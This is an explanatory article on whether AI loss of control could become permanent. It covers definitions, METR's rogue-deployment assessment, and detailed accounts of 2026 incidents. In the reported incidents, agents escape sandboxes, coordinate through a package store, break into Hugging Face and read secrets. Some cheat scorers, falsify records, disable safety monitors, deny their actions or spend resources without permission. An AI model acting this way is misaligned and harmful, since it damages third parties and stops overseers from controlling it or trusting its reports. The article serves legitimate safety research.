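# Could a loss of control over frontier AI become permanent, and is the time to reverse it running out?

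## What does it mean to lose control of an AI model for good?

In the study of artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about this back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The concern became a practical matter in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. People stopped those agents, and they have regained control in every other case known so far. A loss of control would be permanent if people could no longer undo it by any means available to them.

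### Why people can normally switch a model off

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, explain a medical result and draft a contract. Developers train a model with a program that runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network of numbers, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the output. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

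Running a trained model (inference) takes far less hardware than training it, so a group that could never have built a frontier model may be able to run one.

An agent is a model that is given tools and a goal and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. The model itself only produces text. A program around it reads that text, carries out any commands in it, such as opening a web page, running code or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

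Ending a loss of control is normally easy, because a model acts only while processors are using its weights to calculate its next output. Those processors belong to someone, stand in a building and need electricity, so the operator can end the program, withdraw the passwords and keys that the agent uses, disconnect the machines or cut the power. Developers also rely on containment, the technical and organisational barriers that keep a model's actions and weights where the developer wants them.

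All this works only if the operator knows that something is wrong, knows which machines the model is running on, has authority over them, and holds the only copies. Exfiltration, the copying of a model's weights to hardware that its developer does not control, would break the last condition and probably the others. A self-sovereign agent, one that obtained and paid for its own computing power and ran on machines belonging to several owners, would leave the developer with no way to switch it off. Even when an agent can be switched off, doing so does not undo what it has already done.

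### Two definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They exclude ordinary cases in which an AI system produces something its developer or user did not want. They focus on active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines human control. They mostly leave aside passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control.

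The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September 2026. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for any case where people have no reliable way to steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The definition includes no condition about whether humans can regain control.

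Suppose that AI agents run loose for a weekend until an engineer finds them and shuts them down. This is a loss of control under the panel's definition, but under Bengio and colleagues' definition it is one only if the shutdown was ruinously expensive. Read literally, neither definition covers a criminal who steals a model and can direct it, because a human still has control.

Everyday usage has followed the broader sense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, the Hindustan Times reported. The same article says the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day over the 30 days to 7 August. Under the narrower definition used by Bengio and colleagues, there have arguably been none to date.

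Neither definition covers only permanent losses of control. The panel's includes losses of any duration. The one from Bengio and colleagues includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as cases where it is "impossible", and only the latter are permanent.

It also matters who has lost control, and of what. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of the literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that it comes in levels and always belongs to a particular person or group. A company may lose control of one agent and keep control of its data centre. It may also lose a model that it cannot retrieve but that a government with the power to seize machines could. That loss is permanent only for the company. The means "open to them"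 therefore depend on who "they" are, and the more important question is whether a loss is permanent for everyone together, including governments.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed degrees of loss of control, whereas a definition can only rule a case in or out. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning passages that either narrated the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. They kept scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from governance documents, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Of the 40 scenarios that remained, they judged 12 to have outcomes concrete enough for an estimate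 of their economic cost.

Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 events on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm, which requires both preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to the difficulty of stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall. Persistence doesn't cover repairing the damage, which would correspond to setting the fallen dominoes upright.

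Money serves as the measure on both axes, on the reasoning that a disaster generally costs more if it hurts more people or takes longer to interrupt. For half the scenarios Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other half they made rough calculations of their own. The scale is logarithmic:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

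The scale runs from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion, and each tenfold increase adds a little under 7 points. Two thresholds divide the graph. The lower one is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. It comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The upper threshold is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

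| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios placed there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain; below the lower threshold | 0 | An AI coding system wiped a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containment is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | 8 | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure; people take the systems offline and recover slowly |
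| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent | 4 | Human extinction |

Of the eight bounded scenarios, two concern critical infrastructure and two concern engineered pandemics. The others concern a large-scale war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The least costly scenario costs about $30 billion, some twenty times the lower threshold. Stix and colleagues infer from this gap that writers do not use "loss of control" to mean present-day mishaps, and exclude deviation from the term. The gap is evidence of how authors used the term up to 2025, but people who write scenarios have reason to pick dramatic ones, and the UN panel has since settled on a definition that requires no minimum level of damage.

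Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money is an imperfect measure and that none of their boundaries is exact. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the work, calls the taxonomy approximate. Extinction is unusually easy to price, which may be why it makes up a third of the sample. Human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide much, is missing because its outcome is too uncertain to estimate. Stix and colleagues also did not try to estimate how likely any scenario is.

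Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same figure on both axes, which they believed to be roughly equivalent in these 12 cases. All the points must therefore lie on a single diagonal, and the graph cannot show an event that is terrible but brief, or one that is mild but unstoppable. An AI system that ran for decades on other people's machines and did little damage would be a permanent loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it would fall well short of "strict".

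### Recovery in five steps

It helps to take recovery apart and ask what could make each piece of it impossible.

1. Notice the loss. Somebody has to learn that a system is acting outside its limits. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.
2. Locate the system. This means finding the machines it runs on, the accounts it uses and the countries they are in.
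3. Stop it. People need access to those machines, legal authority over their owners, or the power to disconnect them.
4. Verify that no copy remains. A copy of the weights may be sitting unused on a disk under another name, and the searchers have to show that something does not exist.
5. Restore what the system damaged. This covers data, software and passwords, and above all the tools with which people oversee AI systems.

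A loss of control becomes permanent when people can no longer carry out one necessary step. Not every step is necessary in every case. The fourth is unnecessary if logs show that the weights never left the developer's machines, and the fifth is necessary only where people need the damaged thing to direct or stop AI systems. Without that restriction, every data theft would count as a permanent loss of control, because nobody can make thieves forget what they stole.

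The abilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control would hinder different steps in regaining it. If a system conceals its behaviour from monitors, the loss is harder to notice. If it copies its code and weights to new hardware, it is harder to find the copies and check whether any remain. A system with offensive abilities might deter or block people who try to regain control, making it harder to stop.

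Recovery fails if any necessary step fails, so good odds at each step can still give poor odds overall. If all five steps are necessary, and people have a 90% chance of eventually completing each one after completing those before it, their chance of completing all five is about 59%.

**Illustration with invented figures**

| Step | Chance of completing this step | Chance of completing every step so far |
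|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90% | 90% |
| Locate | 90% | 81% |
| Stop | 90% | 73% |
| Verify | 90% | 66% |
| Restore | 90% | 59% |

If people had a 90% chance of eventually completing each of five steps, multiplying those chances would give a 59% chance of completing all five. The 90% is hypothetical and only shows how the steps combine. To reach 95% overall, people would need about 99% at each step. Each figure has to cover all attempts at a step, because a search that fails in March may succeed in June. Using figures for single attempts would make permanent loss of control look far more likely than it is.

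### What exactly would be irreversible?

People who call a loss of control irreversible may mean that the AI can never be brought back under control, that the harm it did can't be undone, or that people have permanently lost the ability to restrain later systems. The arguments for each claim are different.

Control of an AI system is lost for good if the system keeps running, or could start again, and nobody can reach every copy. Regaining control would require locating every copy, stopping it, and verifying that it has stopped. The loss can be permanent even if the system does little harm.

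Harm from an AI can be irreversible even when the AI itself is under control. If an agent helped release a pathogen and its operator switched it off an hour later, the operator would have full control of the agent, but the epidemic would continue. Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, covers halting the epidemic but not the deaths that had already occurred.

People could lose the ability to restrain later AI systems even if no model had escaped and no disaster had occurred. That ability depends on things outside any single model, such as institutions with the authority to act, staff who still know how to do the work without AI, and some way of halting development. Chin and colleagues point out that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. They also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to shape the world in ways that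 people want, and they note that writers often assume that one leads to the other without showing how.

Each kind can occur without the others, so evidence for one should not be treated as evidence for another. For example, a demonstration that a model can copy itself is evidence about the AI's freedom, but it provides very little evidence about whether governments could still restrain the next model.

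### Permanence shows only afterwards

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, argue that observers can fully see a loss of control only once it has happened, when nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down. By then it may be too late to prevent. Permanence is even harder to observe. People can disprove it by recovering control, but until they do, a temporary loss looks the same as a permanent one. They may also wrongly announce a recovery while a copy of the system survives somewhere. The moment of loss can also be difficult to identify, according to Stix and colleagues, who describe loss of control as a creeping problem whose damage may come much later.

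Huang and colleagues tried to predict loss of control. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motives, capability to do harm and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores because they think loss of control requires all three at once. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a case as a failure if the agent reached a harmful objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, didn't catch it. The combined score correlated strongly with each model's average failure rate (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less strongly across individual models and scenarios (0.57).

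That is useful as an early warning, though the monitor was weak and the scenarios combined the same traits that the scores measure. It is less useful for judging whether a loss of control could be permanent. The monitor examined each case after the agent had finished, so the experiment tested whether a model could do harm unnoticed. It did not test whether people could then have found the model, stopped it and deleted any copies.

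## Could the agents of early 2026 have escaped and stayed at large?

The experiment by Huang and colleagues left open whether people could find a runaway model and stop it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, studied that question with the help of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers the agents those companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations of their own on the companies' computers, but that they could not have made those operations very hard to shut down.

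METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. No second report seems to have appeared by early December, so the conclusion is still based on models more than eight months old.

### What is a rogue deployment?

METR was looking for rogue deployments, which it defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to speed up a program. The agent has the engineer's permissions, so it can start jobs on the company's processors, and it starts one in which more copies of the model work on the problem. The engineer never asked for those copies and doesn't know about them, and they keep running after the engineer goes home.

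A persistent rogue deployment inside the company doesn't require exfiltration, because the company's machines already hold the weights. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) lists such a deployment and a model copying itself to outside machines as separate routes to harm.

A company can switch off its own machines but not other people's, so a model that copied itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop. To do that, it would first need access to its own weights. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve that access, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a group that covers AI risk. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had none that was publicly known. METR's report examined a possible first stage of an escape and does not settle how long a copy could survive outside.

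Agents inside AI companies work next to very large stocks of AI processors, often before outsiders know their models exist. Two cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed within a week of each other in July involved model versions that the public could not use, as Transformer noted in *Internal AI deployments have people worried*.

### What the companies shared

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which confidential details it could disclose.

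Tests of a model alone measure what it can do and, less reliably, what it tends to do. A rogue deployment also depends on the permissions a company gives its agents and on who is watching them, so the exercise assessed whole companies. METR therefore sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

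### Means

METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. 80,000 Hours reported that the strongest agents completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, agents finished work that would take people weeks.

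The agents did much worse without quick feedback on their progress. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It made no money over four runs. Separately, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

Starting a small rogue deployment mostly takes the first kind of ability. According to 80,000 Hours, agents could take about as much computing power as the employee they worked for could use, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from an employee who wasn't looking closely.

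### Motive

Most of the evidence on motive concerns cheating. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments or gave themselves extra privileges. Others made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

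Cheating became very common on the hardest tasks. When METR made one programming task difficult enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates because most of their tests use problems a model can solve honestly. But 80,000 Hours cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model.

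Training can produce this behaviour without any developer wanting it. A developer tries to reward a model for solving problems, but can only reward what looks like a solution. Whenever the model cheats and the checker misses it, training reinforces the cheating.

The same process can give an agent a reason to take computing power. Agents usually work under a limit on how much computing power they may use, and a task that runs out of credit fails. In one case, Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. The agent noted in its reasoning that the scorer checked only the output, then found a free model online and used that instead. 80,000 Hours considers the need for extra resources the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment.

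METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It also put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, so it based its finding on motive mainly on what agents did while trying to complete ordinary tasks and tests. That makes the finding more credible but narrower. An agent that takes extra processors to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep them afterwards, unless the task is open-ended. The incidents are much better evidence that an agent might start a rogue deployment than that it would defend one against shutdown.

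### Opportunity

Agents often work with all the permissions of the employee who uses them, because asking for approval at every step slows the work down. Monitoring systems are supposed to make up for this. The four companies' systems caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model got past its monitors with modest effort, but expected a real model to be caught within days or at most weeks.

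METR's main source of reassurance was the chain of thought. None of the companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down, so a model with an elaborate plan would have to write it where a monitor could read it. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained this text to look legible. Such training might have made the text less trustworthy as evidence. Monitors with access to the researcher's own notes and brainstorming would have caught him almost immediately.

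The evidence on opportunity is uneven across the companies. Anthropic was the first to let an outside analyst test its monitoring from within, so for the other three, METR relied more on the companies' own accounts. The weaknesses found at Anthropic are therefore not evidence that its monitoring was worse than theirs.

### How robust is "robust"?

METR judged robustness by how determined a response a rogue deployment could withstand.

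| The company's response | Could a rogue deployment have withstood it in early 2026? |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the employee using the agent | Plausibly, if it was small |
| An active investigation | Agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale |
| A high-priority effort to shut it down | No |

Of the five steps of recovery, the first row covers noticing the loss, the second covers noticing and locating it, and the third covers stopping it. The claim in the second row is limited to deployments of "significant scale". METR did not claim that an investigation would have found every smaller deployment, which could be about the size of a single running copy of a frontier model.

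METR also wrote that agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours dropped the qualifier in its summary, saying that models now have all three. METR combined separate evidence about means, motive and opportunity, which supports the weaker claim better. That evidence does not show how often an agent would use all three to start a rogue deployment.

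### Why METR thought the agents would fail

To keep a rogue deployment going for weeks, the agents have to make a long series of correct decisions. They have to work out what is monitoring them, keep their access, coordinate with one another, and leave no suspicious traces in the company's technical and billing records. If somebody investigates, all those records have to be consistent with one another.

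The agents that METR examined made obvious mistakes, offered justifications that didn't hold together, and drew attention to themselves while checking whether their sabotage had worked. They also judged strategies poorly. The researcher inside Anthropic compiled 16 strategies that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Devising a good strategy is probably even harder than recognising one.

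METR links these failures to a more general weakness. Agents do best when they can make many small attempts, see immediately whether each one worked, and build on the successes, which METR calls hill-climbing. An agent can speed up a slow program this way by timing each version, but it cannot safely practise hiding from an investigator, because it may not get another chance after its first failure.

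This is a good reason to think that the agents of early 2026 would have been caught, but the protection could weaken quickly. Suppose a rogue deployment has to make 300 decisions and any mistake exposes it. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each decision, it has about a 5% chance of surviving. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.1%, its chance of surviving rises to about 74%. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes are not independent and do not always lead to exposure, but they show how a seemingly modest gain in reliability could turn near-certain failure into likely success. Developers are also working hard to improve the planning and judgement that the agents lacked, because those abilities would make them more useful for ordinary work.

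### How independent was the assessment?

The participating companies could not veto the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could leave without public notice before approving the release of its confidential information, and could redact or anonymise details about itself. METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

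METR also acknowledged that the companies influenced it in a softer way. Its work depends on good relations with them, so it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions.

These limits cast more doubt on the reassuring half of the verdict, because a redaction or an omitted criticism could hide a weakness that would help a rogue deployment survive. The companies had little to gain from a finding that their agents could start rogue deployments, so their influence is unlikely to have exaggerated it. Readers also cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

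The terms of METR's later work have varied a good deal. OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to one week of events and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under that arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

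METR's conclusion is about rogue deployments, so even with better access it would not rule out an agent that stayed at its assigned work and quietly skewed the results. Such an agent would not count as a rogue deployment, because people would know it was running and would have given it permission.

### The International AI Safety Report's earlier verdict

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 held that sustained autonomous operation and persistence were not yet feasible for AI systems. METR also denied that AI systems could keep operating on their own for long, but added that they might manage to start doing so.

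Later evidence largely undercuts the claim that agents could not operate autonomously for long periods. By May, METR had seen agents finish software projects that would take a human weeks. The Indian Express reported that during the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked through several systems over two months before anyone realised what they were doing. Many agents were involved, so no single one necessarily ran for the full two months, but the episode is still hard to reconcile with the claim.

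The claim about persistence has held up better. People regained control in every known case once they acted, which fits METR's view that agents could not survive a serious effort to shut them down. But the summer's cases show a gap between the first and second rows of the table. An agent that cannot resist an active investigation can still stay at large until somebody suspects something and starts one. In the incidents that Transformer reviewed in *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months.

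AI monitors may also be poor at reading a rogue agent's chain of thought. METR used AI models to help analyse the records of the OpenAI incident, and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described the AI analysis as "very credulous". Detailed human supervision is often impossible because of the speed and volume of agents' work, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*.

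### A forecast that nobody has yet checked

In May METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase "substantially in the coming months". Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes the condition METR attached, "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring". The forecast depends on safeguards as well as agents, so better agents alone would not prove it right. METR gave no figure for the increase, which makes the forecast hard to score.

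The agents have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported rapid gains that were becoming harder to measure. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that month that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

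Evidence about the other side of the contest is thinner. In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own misalignment risks, but they used only the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much deeper access. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That review concerned the automation of AI research at one company, so it was no substitute for repeating the robustness test at all four.

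Even a second round might not give an answer that stays firm for long. Ajeya Cotra, who led the May report with Wijk, called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

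## What happened when AI agents broke out in 2026?

On 12 May 2026, a week before METR published its report on rogue deployments, an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a file it had no permitted way to get. It left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking whoever had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used a message board of this kind to organise the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account on 26 August, OpenAI in a technical report and METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

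### From the first note to the shutdown

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments with little or no internet access. The package store was one of the few outside services the agents could reach. When a task depended on something unavailable, some agents looked for a way out through the store.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws, gave themselves administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call linked the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

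The store crashed late on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. Staff investigating the crash found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover, took the store offline on 5 July, and had a rebuilt version running the next day. The incident managers had not realised that agents were communicating with one another, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening.

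Of the tens of thousands of agents taking the test, METR counted about 1,200 on the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the group developed its own conventions for pausing or vetoing work.

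On 10 July an agent found 14 working access keys that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, and it posted them on the board. Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its customers, on 11 July. About 700 joined the attack. Over two days they ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who reviewed the company's timeline.

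Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its own systems, and by 20 July the investigation had led staff to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

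| What the agents did | Began | OpenAI noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another | 12 May | Around 26 May | About 14 days |
| Took administrator rights over the package store | 26 June | 27 June as odd activity, 5 July as a takeover | 1 day, then 9 |
| Reached the internet again after the rebuild | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
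| Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July | Same day |

OpenAI took two months to understand the activity, even though its staff had seen parts of it at least three times before 19 July. Quick detection did not always lead to a quick response either. On 19 July the alarm came at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the test runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a central store and took full control of one of the machines hosting their environment.

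### Did the agents get beyond OpenAI's reach?

The agents seem not to have taken any model weights. OpenAI lists passwords, source code and datasets among the things they took, but no weights, and it describes no copy of either model running on anyone else's hardware. It could therefore have stopped every agent by stopping the tests, if it had known there was a reason to. It is harder to judge how close the agents came to the weights, because OpenAI does not say whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to them. It has since moved the research model's weights to restricted storage.

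Agents did use other people's computers. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left a sandbox open to anyone on the internet, and agents ran commands there and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own platform was not compromised. On Hugging Face's servers, agents left a program that kept checking for new instructions. These machines ran scripts and passed on traffic, while the models directing the agents kept running at OpenAI. An agent that uses outside computers this way can do wider damage, but it still depends on the company that runs it.

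The agents showed little sign of trying to survive. METR found that many risked ruining their own task or crashing their own run to gather information for the group. Other agents pressed those with little budget left to volunteer. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. Those that gave a reason always said it was to trick the test's automatic scorer, and METR saw no case in which the aim was to deceive people.

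The agents' access outlasted the agents themselves. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need any earlier agent to be running or any hidden program to be in place. A search only for surviving agents would have missed the keys and code, so the fourth step of recovery, verifying that no copy remains, must also cover keys and tools that a later agent could use.

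OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. A large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and METR could not find out why. The remaining agents had learned little of use from Hugging Face before it shut them out. OpenAI acted on 20 July, and it took only hours to end six workloads that agents had started, disable 311 message-board folders and remove 22 administrator accounts. This fits METR's view that a rogue deployment could not withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down, but the test was easy because the agents were not defending themselves.

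The cleanup took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 29 July the company found one more version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI was searching its own machines, with full authority and complete records, and still missed this version for six days.

People could not undo the copying of data. Agents posted some private Hugging Face data publicly, and nobody can be sure who saw it. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to a lawsuit by the state of California described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Neither company reported damage that took away people's ability to direct or stop AI systems.

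### The same questions put to other cases

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases, three of them on 30 July. Unlike the agents in OpenAI's cases, these agents did not have to break out, because the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. At least one agent attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's.

In the table, the Anthropic cases and the 18 November case come from the Hindustan Times. The Medicare case and the September training run come from Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and the October cases come from NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. None of the three sources reported that model weights had left a company.

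| Case | What the agent did | Resistance to control | What ended it | What people could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system | None; it tried to abort and failed | Not reported | It had read a user's personal information |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's system | None reported | Not reported | It had downloaded user data and deleted records |
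| Anthropic, internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | None | It backed off by itself | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | None reported | Not reported | Real systems had installed the package |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | Gained access without authorisation | None reported | Not reported | It had opened private files |
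| OpenAI, training run, 20 September | Got round network limits and used an outside chatbot | None reported | Staff stopped the run | Nothing reported |
| OpenAI, two coding jobs, 3 and 6 October | Switched off safety alerts; removed a monitor | One agent denied what it had done | Not reported | Nothing reported |
| OpenAI, email scripts, disclosed 18 November | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient | None reported | It never ran the scripts | Nothing |

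Most of these agents went too far in pursuit of a task, as the Hugging Face attackers did on a larger scale. The Medicare agent was looking up public spending on medicines, and the agent in the September training run was trying to find out who had written a blog post.

The October cases are the most worrying, because people rely on monitoring to notice every other problem. OpenAI had told one agent not to send messages on a workplace chat app, and the agent took this as permission to switch off the alerts that went to the security team. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off. It could not say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

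A few agents have also sought money or computing power, as a self-sovereign agent would have to. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted attempts to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside servers, according to the Hindustan Times. Neither report describes an agent paying for its own hardware.

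In deliberate tests in August, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. A model that can persuade a person to help it has a way around technical barriers. These results show a tendency under test conditions, but they don't show whether anyone could have stopped the models afterwards.

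OpenAI dominates the public list of incidents, but this is weak evidence that its agents behave worse than others, because the company has searched its records harder since July and published more of what it found. The Decoder noted that the incidents in METR's May report were spread across all the major AI companies.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

Stuart Russell regards the July events as a real loss of control. He said at the conference in November that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI's report largely supports him. Agents held administrator rights over the package store for nine days in June and July, and on 19 July they gained administrator rights over a cluster in the company's research environment. OpenAI has not said how much of its infrastructure this represented.

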